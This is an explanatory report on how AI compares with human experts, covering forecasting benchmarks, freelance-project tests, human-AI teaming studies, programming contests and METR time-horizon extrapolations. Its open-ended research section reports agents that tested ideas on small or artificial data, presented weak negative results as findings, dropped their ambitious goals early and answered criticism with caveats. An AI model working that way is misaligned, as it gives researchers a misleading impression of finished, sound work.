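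AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi AI now ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

The Institute describes the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on both kinds of question combined, meaning that chance could plausibly explain the differences in accuracy. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck in which questions came up would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time (a p-value of 0.41). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference real. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems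 it was between 14% and 16%, which is also too high to show a difference but is weaker support for parity.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, because with few enough questions even a mediocre forecaster would be statistically indistinguishable from a superb one. The Institute itself concludes that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The Institute also relies on old human predictions, which it last collected from superforecasters in 2024. It compares them with today's systems using a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

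It is unclear from the announcement whether the superforecasters could use AI. They worked either unaided or with AI from 2024 or earlier. The comparison doesn't measure how well a superforecaster would do with Cassi's system.

### Whole projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers on Upwork to complete, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the average price was $633. Scale Labs doesn't specify which tools the freelancers used.

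Three evaluators compare each AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as at least as good. They agree 94.4% of the time, more often than GDPval's graders do.

The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than eight months later, reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had earlier scored 16.1%, but on only 218 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model. It would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

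Many of the failures are basic. Of the failed projects Scale Labs analyzed, 46% had amateurish work and 36% were incomplete, with some counted in both groups. When a client wanted a bathroom redesigned, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape.

Nobody has yet found a cheap way to catch flaws like these. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.25%. Checking a 3D model properly requires opening it in professional software, which is one of the skills the AI workers lack.

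AI scores much higher on two further tests, mainly because they award partial credit. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), developed with more than 250 industry experts, covers long professional tasks in 55 fields. It scores AI on verifiable outcomes and doesn't compare it directly with a person. When the test came out in June, the AI systems fully completed, on average, fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained another 5.2 points in November on what it describes as the partial-credit measure.

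The other is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in which an AI uses a computer to do long jobs that involve several programs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) says the test has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, and reports partial scores separately from the share of tasks fully completed. GPT-6 Astra's partial score was 72.6% on a subset that works without internet access, and OpenAI estimates that it took about 40 minutes per task. Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

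An AI that does 70% of every task gets a partial score of 70% without finishing any of them. An employer might still find that useful, since a person could do the rest, but it isn't evidence that AI can replace an expert. The Remote Labor Index's 15.8% is more informative about whether it can.

### Open-ended research

In most tests of AI research, a model has to improve a measurable result, such as how fast a small language model trains. AI agents have already beaten human experts at some of these. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents could also decide what to try and what would count as an answer.

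An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each of two papers that AI researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. It did not see the papers themselves, and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions and may have used AI, so the standard was a good published paper, whether produced with or without AI.

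The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

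Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach. But the AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own, never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Both agents stopped with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

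Some AI-written papers have passed blind review, including one at a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Why AI is so uneven

AI can solve research-level mathematics problems and still fail at tasks that a person with that ability would normally find easy, such as copying footnotes. This is partly because of how companies train it. They can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but scoring an essay or a choice of research question is much harder. According to the Epoch newsletter, AI companies also have more to gain from improving their models' coding than their writing. The US has about 1.7 million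 software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with roughly 350,000 writing jobs at about half that pay.

AI is also weak at operating a computer by sight. The newsletter cites a finding that METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than in METR's headline results.

How long a job takes a person can also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates do not fall as projects get longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. This is a problem for Ngo's *t*-AGI scale, which grades AI by how long experts are given for a task. On GDPval, however, AI does best on tasks under two hours, perhaps because its tasks are more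 alike than those on the Remote Labor Index.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They concluded that AI mostly improves broadly and continuously instead of jumping ahead in narrow areas. However, they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly help with. AI may well be improving evenly on those tasks while remaining far behind on others, such as video editing or running a research project.

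### Why the weakest areas set the date

Uneven ability matters most in long projects, because failing one step can ruin the whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an AI gets nine of them right 99% of the time and the tenth right 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes about 18% of projects, although its average success rate per step is 91%. Raising its success rate on the tenth step to 90% would increase that to about 82%, while perfecting the other nine would increase it only to 20%.

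The same applies to the date when AI beats experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. Suppose AI already beats experts at 70 of 100 equally important tasks, will beat them at another 20 in three years, and will beat them at the last ten in ten years. It then already beats experts at most tasks, but will take three years to reach 90% of tasks and ten years to reach 95%. If AI became twice as good at the first 70, its average score would rise sharply, but none of these dates would change.

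A high average on GDPval is therefore weak evidence that TED-AI is close. An overall win rate hides differences between occupations, and in the original 2025 results every model did poorly in some occupations while several were near parity in others. Tests also tend to leave out the hardest parts of a job. *DeliverBench* (2026) turns projects lasting weeks or months into tests with the help of lawyers and bankers, who have to repair or exclude anything that the supplied evidence can't settle. Fair grading requires this, but it means the tests don't measure whether an AI can notice that evidence is missing and work out whom to ask for it, which is part of a lawyer's job.

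AI can also improve quickly in areas where it is weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 0.19 out of 1 on a test of reading sheet music, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 0.84. Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index was about six times the best score at the test's launch. So forecasters can't tell from a low score today how long a weakness will last.

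Predicting which weakness AI will overcome last is even harder. The Epoch newsletter gives the example of preparing for a podcast. Once AI can write better questions than the staff, the difficult part becomes asking a good follow-up during the conversation, which nobody had thought of as a separate task. The author expects people to name dates that are too early when they reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do that task.

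## Do experts who use AI still beat AI working alone?

Whether experts who use AI still beat AI alone depends on the task, and few studies have tested it properly. A proper test compares experts alone, AI alone, and experts using that same AI. On short tasks where AI is already better than the expert, adding the expert often makes the result worse. On long or messy work, AI still often fails without an expert. The best-documented change is in chess, where people and machines together were once better than either alone, but people eventually stopped improving the result.

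### The chess precedent

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each could consult a chess program. Kasparov described the match in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

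In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, the mixed teams beat even the strongest machines. Hydra, a chess supercomputer and the best AI of the day, lost to a strong player using weaker AI on an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who skillfully directed three computers at once.

It is harder to say when people stopped adding anything to a chess program's play. One common marker is the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle event that a chess program won without human help. A single tournament can't prove that people no longer helped, but correspondence chess offers further evidence. Its players are still allowed to use chess programs, and nearly all top games are now draws, as we would expect if both sides mostly followed the computer's advice.

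People therefore remained useful for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for about twenty. The chess timeline is a poor guide to how long the same stage will last in other fields, because a chess program is given the whole board and all the rules, whereas an AI drafting a contract may not be told why the client wants it.

### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about 2 points.

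The team has to beat both the expert alone and the AI alone, which is a demanding standard. Suppose a radiologist spots 70% of tumours, an AI spots 80%, and together they spot 77%. The AI helped the radiologist, but the team still counts as a loss because the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams usually beat people working alone.

The average also combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, working together tended to improve on what the people could do alone, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying an image. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, but they made up only about a tenth of the results.

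The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so most tested AI that gave a label or a score, and few tested AI that could draft or discuss a document. The size of the loss may be out of date, but the split is more likely to last because it can follow from simple arithmetic.

### How the same expert can go from helping to hurting

Suppose an expert reviews an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions and reverses the ones she disagrees with. She reverses 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 100 questions as the AI improves and these percentages stay the same.

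| AI's correct answers alone | Wrong answers she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Correct answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

As the AI improves, the expert has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil, so she has to be more selective to keep helping. If she overruled the AI only when she was surest it was wrong, correcting 30% of its wrong answers and spoiling 1% of its right ones, she would raise the best AI's score from 90 to about 92. If she always deferred to the AI, she would only match its score, as in the earlier argument about deference.

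Experts find it hard to know when to defer to AI, and some defer too much. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group on a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of those working without AI, 84% got the right answer, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

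The consultants with AI also finished faster, and their answers scored higher for coherence. A manager reading them would have had trouble telling that more of them were wrong. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would probably do better on that problem. But a more capable AI's remaining mistakes can be harder to spot, so people's judgement about when to trust it may not improve as fast as the AI does.

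### Ventures, advertisements and diagnoses

More recent tests have found several cases where AI did best alone. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues ran a tournament to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money from crowdfunding (Smelser 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*). The projects launched after the AI models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen the results. The models made 870 pairwise comparisons, enough to match every project against every other one twice, and the researchers compared the models' rankings with predictions from 346 managers and three investors.

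At best, humans picked the winner in about three out of five pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked it in nearly four out of five. Combining human and AI judgements gave worse predictions than using the AI alone, a result the researchers call the "augmentation trap".

The managers may still have had something to add. Suppose an AI's forecasts typically miss by 10 points and a manager's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average of the two would typically miss by about 11, which is worse than the AI alone. But an average that gave the AI 80% of the weight and the manager 20% would miss by about 9. So when combining forecasts makes them less accurate, the reason may be that people's forecasts got too much weight.

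Csaszar attributes the result to the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that pooling separate judgements cancels out errors. Pooling forecasts is different from letting a manager read the AI's forecast, question it and decide whether to change it. The tournament also measured fundraising, which is easier to score than a company's success. Csaszar doesn't claim that strategy has had its "chess moment".

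Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, by human experts with AI editing the results, and by AI alone, according to *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025). The advertisements made entirely by AI did best, raising the share of people who clicked by 19% in an online trial. Those that experts made and AI edited did worse than those that experts made without AI.

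This shows that AI can be a bad editor of human work, but the researchers didn't test whether experts could improve advertisements that AI made. That test would be more useful, because an expert would work this way with an AI that is better than she is. When people learned that AI had made an advertisement, their likelihood of buying the product fell by almost a third.

Doctors who use AI can do worse than the AI alone because they don't defer to it enough. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in JAMA Network Open, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 mostly didn't copy its answers, though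 doing so would have let them match its score.

The cases had already been written up, which removes much of a doctor's job. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom or lie about how much he drinks, and the doctor has to decide what to ask him. The trial is good evidence that giving doctors access to a model that diagnoses better than they do isn't enough to improve their diagnoses, but it provides little evidence on whether GPT-4 could have replaced them.

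The order of work may matter too. Kahn describes another study in which doctors and ChatGPT together made better diagnoses than either could alone, but only when ChatGPT went first and the doctor gave a second opinion. When the doctor went first, they did worse together than ChatGPT alone. Kahn gives no figures for the size of the difference. The study suggests that some of the losses in these experiments come from bad ways of working together, which people could fix without changing the AI.

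### Competitive programming

Programming contests have gone from a human win to a clear AI win in a year. The Japanese platform AtCoder runs two kinds of contests. Its algorithm contests require exact solutions to difficult mathematical problems. Its heuristic contests use problems too hard to solve perfectly in the time available, such as planning deliveries or factory production, and rank programs by how good their answers are. Every year AtCoder invites 12 leading competitors in each kind to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo.

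Przemysław Dębiak, a programmer known as Psyho, won the 2025 heuristic final. He beat an OpenAI model by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon*.

OpenAI's system won both AtCoder finals in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five algorithm problems, including two that no human finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve one of the five.

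The heuristic final lasted two days. Contestants had to arrange mirrors and other parts on a grid to produce 100 different levels of stage lighting, with a limit on how often they could change the layout. The organisers had chosen a problem they hoped would suit humans. The AI scored about seven times as much as the best human, according to 안's report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. That ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on how the problem awards points, so Psyho's estimate of the time people would need is more helpful. He told Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the AI, though he wasn't confident about the number.

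These results are evidence about experts who use AI only if the finalists were allowed to use it. AtCoder bans generative AI in its regular algorithm contests, so the AI most likely beat unaided experts in the algorithm final. The heuristic finalists could reportedly use AI to write code for their own ideas, but the official contest page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), doesn't confirm this.

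It would match AtCoder's usual policy or be slightly stricter. According to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), the regular heuristic contests had let people use AI to come up with ideas and write code, but not to improve a program automatically by running it, checking the score and trying again.

If finalists could use AI on either basis, they lost while using it. But they couldn't give an AI the whole problem and let it experiment on its own, as OpenAI's system could. They also didn't have the same AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was only just being released that week, with extra software that let it use more computing power on each problem. So at most, OpenAI's system beat experts who had slightly older AI and limits on how they could use it. That doesn't establish supremacy, which would require that people working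 with OpenAI's own system make its results worse.

An earlier contest had clearer rules, though its winner was less impressive. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a regular four-hour heuristic contest with 804 human participants. Contestants had to plan production in a factory where machines make other machines. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and cost about $1,300 to run. It took the lead with its first submissions two hours in, lost and regained it in a close contest with one of the best human programmers, and won with a method the organisers hadn't expected.

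Those 804 people could use AI within AtCoder's limits, though we don't know how many did. In earlier contests the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd, and its overall rating would have put it 66th among active users. Its win shows that AI alone could already beat the best people with AI in a single four-hour contest, but not that it was better than them overall.

AtCoder has since banned chatbots from its short heuristic contests, starting on 29 August 2026, although contestants may still use some code-completion tools. It worried that AI could now do most of the work from the problem statement alone, and that people who paid for better AI would have an unfair advantage. For its longer contests, it plans one division where people cannot use AI and another where it expects them to. If it also let AI systems enter on their own, the same contest would compare unaided people, people using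 AI, and AI alone.

### Evidence that people still add something

An expert who knows when to ignore an AI should still beat it at any task she can do better than it on her own. That includes most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, 84% of which Claude Fable 5 failed.

Some evidence also comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security, covering the announcement, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

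The meaning of this figure depends partly on what kind of help people gave. A bit more engineering might remove the need for people to grant permissions or restart crashed programs, but noticing that the agent is answering the wrong question is much harder to automate. We also don't know how many of the tasks would have succeeded without any help. Still, the tasks were well defined and OpenAI's staff are unusually good at using its models, so the figure is evidence against the idea that AI can already run research projects by itself.

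Measurements of how much AI helps people don't show whether experts who use AI beat AI working alone, though they are sometimes mistaken for evidence on this. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

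METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the real effect could have been zero. METR suspected that the benefit was larger, because some developers kept tasks out of the trial that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

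METR also helped organise a hackathon in San Francisco that randomly assigned 37 teams to work with or without AI. The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reports that three teams of each kind reached the final and that an AI-assisted team won. With so few finalists, this is very weak evidence that AI helped.

The 2025 slowdown is out of date, so it isn't good evidence that current AI makes developers slower. But neither trial tested AI working alone, so the results, like the speed-up at Anthropic, don't show how much people still add.

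### Missing context and the price of checking

Experts often know things that nobody has told the AI. Kahn interviewed Chris Kercher, a lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, where junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing memos. AI now writes many of the first drafts, and the junior lawyers check them. Kercher says the most senior lawyers often get the most out of AI because they can tell whether an argument is likely to work in front of a particular judge.

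Like the chip engineers' unwritten knowledge, this advantage doesn't depend on the lawyer being cleverer than the AI. It could last long after AI becomes better at legal reasoning, or disappear quickly if firms start recording everything for their AI systems to read.

Checking is also useful only if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a lawyer spends 15 minutes checking each AI-written document, at $400 an hour, and this reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 5% to 1%. Each check costs $100 and prevents 0.04 mistakes on average, so it is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $2,500 (0.04 × $2,500 = $100). A document that could lose a million-dollar case is worth checking, but a routine internal summary probably isn't.

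If a better AI made serious mistakes only 1% of the time and checking reduced that to 0.2%, the same 15 minutes would be worth paying for only when a mistake would cost more than $12,500. The lawyer would still improve the documents, but fewer of them would justify her fee. AI alone can therefore overtake experts with AI on cost before it overtakes them on quality. For the same reason, people are likely to stay involved longest where mistakes are expensive, even if the work is easy.

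Legal responsibility could keep people checking documents even longer. At Quinn Emanuel, junior lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of the memos and citations. A firm may therefore keep them in that role because it needs someone to be accountable, whether or not they find many mistakes. This would affect when AI replaces lawyers, but it wouldn't be evidence that a lawyer with AI does better work than AI alone.

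### Why months of work could be different

Nearly all of these tests lasted between a few minutes and two days. People may contribute more to projects that last for months, because small mistakes have time to spread and someone who catches them early can save a lot of work.

Suppose a project has 20 stages, and at each one the AI has a 5% chance of making a mistake that ruins the project. An expert who reviews every stage catches four out of five of these mistakes, which cuts the risk to 1% per stage. On a single stage, the AI succeeds 95% of the time alone and 99% of the time with the expert, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. Over the whole project, the AI succeeds about 36% of the time alone and 82% with the expert.

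The failed research papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied look a bit like this. An experienced researcher might have needed only a few minutes to tell the agents to start again with better data. But nobody has tested how much that would have helped, and she might have had to step in many times.

Longer projects also give people time to learn. A researcher who has worked on a problem for six months knows what has failed and which colleague's results she doesn't trust. An AI can keep notes, but it may not record the details that matter later. Short tests remove this advantage by giving everybody a new problem and all the information they need.

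On the other hand, the expert in the example has to stay alert through all 20 stages. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she may start approving its work without reading it properly. She could also harm a long project by reversing good decisions, as in the earlier example with yes-or-no questions. And if AI gets better at catching its own mistakes, she will have fewer to catch. If it caught four out of five of its mistakes, it would reach the same 82% without her.

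A direct test would have to give the same long projects to experts with current AI and to the AI alone. It would be expensive, since each project could take a team several months and researchers would need many projects to rule out luck. The AI would also be out of date by the time the test ended. METR's slowdown result probably stopped being true within about a year, even though that trial used tasks that took only a few hours each.

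## How do forecasters get a date by extending a trend?

Nobody has tested AI on a large set of projects that take experts months. Forecasters instead measure how fast AI is improving on shorter work, assume it will keep improving at a similar rate, and calculate when it will reach a level they equate with human expertise. Most recent forecasts of this kind start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

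### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take anywhere from a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, to 30 hours.

They then timed skilled professionals on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

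Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve relating its chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. The fitting procedure finds β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the model's 50% time horizon. When a task is *h* long, the two logarithms cancel and the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

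Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The curve gives it a 76% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 24% chance of completing a 64-hour task. If the curve held at the extremes, its 99% horizon would be only about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

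Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

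The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

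### Could the timed humans use AI?

The people METR compared with AI models mostly couldn't use AI themselves. METR banned AI tools for HCAST, the largest group of tasks, with 97 of the original 170, and discarded attempts that broke the rule. People could use AI on the seven RE-Bench tasks, which may have raised the score that the models had to match. The other 66 tasks take less than a minute each, so AI would have had little time to help. The trend therefore mainly compares AI with unaided experts.

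This comparison is looser than the one in TED-AI. The task lengths come only from people who succeeded, and many failed, while the AI needs to succeed just half the time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the humans, they got a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which o3 had already passed. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. Even so, a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and doesn't show that AI and experts are evenly matched on them.

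The timed humans were also new to each project. In a small side experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the staff's. Someone forecasting when AI will match experts who know their project well would therefore divide the horizon by about 5 to 18, which is two to four doublings.

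### How fast the horizon is growing

The published doubling times differ mainly because they cover different years. The long-run figure, for 2019 to 2025, is seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks and re-estimated older models, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

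In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks.

In November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is secondhand, but the doubling time is close to the earlier estimate of four months.

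### Working out a date

To extend the trend, a forecaster divides the target length by the current horizon and counts the doublings needed to multiply the horizon by that amount. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as a 16-hour horizon, so reaching it takes about seven doublings, which multiply the horizon by 128.

The table counts months from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. It uses 16 hours as the 50% horizon and 3 hours 6 minutes as the 80% horizon. A working month is 167 hours.

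| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One-year tasks, 50% success | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| One-year tasks, 80% success | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

For one-year tasks at 50% success, changing the growth rate moves the date from late 2027 to spring 2030. The choice of target matters about as much. If the doubling time stays at four months, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% success in 14 months and one-year tasks at 80% success in 37 months. Two forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore differ by nearly two years if one requires longer tasks and a higher success rate.

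The November reading gives a similar date to the four-month column. Task length must double 5.6 times to go from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year, which takes about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the count starts at Astra's release in September 2026, AI would reach 50% success on one-year tasks in spring 2028.

Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the date. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays the date by about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks at a four-month doubling time. Kwa and colleagues make the same point with OpenAI's o1, which had a 39-minute horizon and was about eight doublings away from one-month tasks, or 4.8 years at the old growth rate. Halving o1's horizon would have added 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would have added 4.8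 years.

The data don't determine the target horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. A year fits Ngo's argument that an AI able to beat experts who have a year for each task would beat them at nearly everything. Kwa and colleagues also point out that an AI able to do every task experts can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so a forecaster who extends this trend to AGI must choose a finite horizon that is long enough.

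### Placing people on a capability index

Another method combines many tests into one scale, places human experts on it, and estimates when AI will reach their level. It uses many tests because a single test is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a good model and an extremely good one can both score 100% on a test, so their scores don't show which is better.

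*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the source of that explanation, avoids the problem by estimating an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test. Suppose an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test. The middling model's results link the two tests, so the old and new models can be compared even though they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach.

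General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026) added people to the scale as if they were models. The lab took human scores from earlier studies and sorted them into groups.

| Human group | Score on the index | When the AI trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
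| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The leading models gained about 0.8 points a year. Top performers scored two points above domain experts, so the trend reaches their level almost two and a half years after it reaches that of domain experts. The lab's 95% range is May 2027 to March 2028, but it leaves out uncertainty about the top performers' score.

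This omission is serious because the lab lists only two results for top performers. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on hard competition problems, and the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, scored 90% on that test. If the correct score for top performers is half a point higher, the date moves by about seven months and falls outside the published range.

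The lab also removed eight tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI, including ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. With those tests included, average people scored higher than experts, because the average people had mostly taken the easy tests and the experts the hard ones. The October 2027 date therefore applies to technical and scientific questions with clear answers. The lab warns that matching experts on these questions doesn't mean AI can replace them at work. The human studies had different rules about tools, but the lab doesn't describe any participants as using AI, so this too is best read as a forecast about unaided experts.

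*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up from the same lab, replaced the single scale with four and made forecasts for three of them. On scientific knowledge, AI had passed every human group by August 2026. This is weak evidence of an ability to do science, because the scale mainly measures recall of facts from a whole field, and every model since 2023 scored above the human groups on it. On long practical tasks, AI was about level with skilled generalists, and the paper forecast that it would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, the paper forecast that AI would reach the level of domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028.

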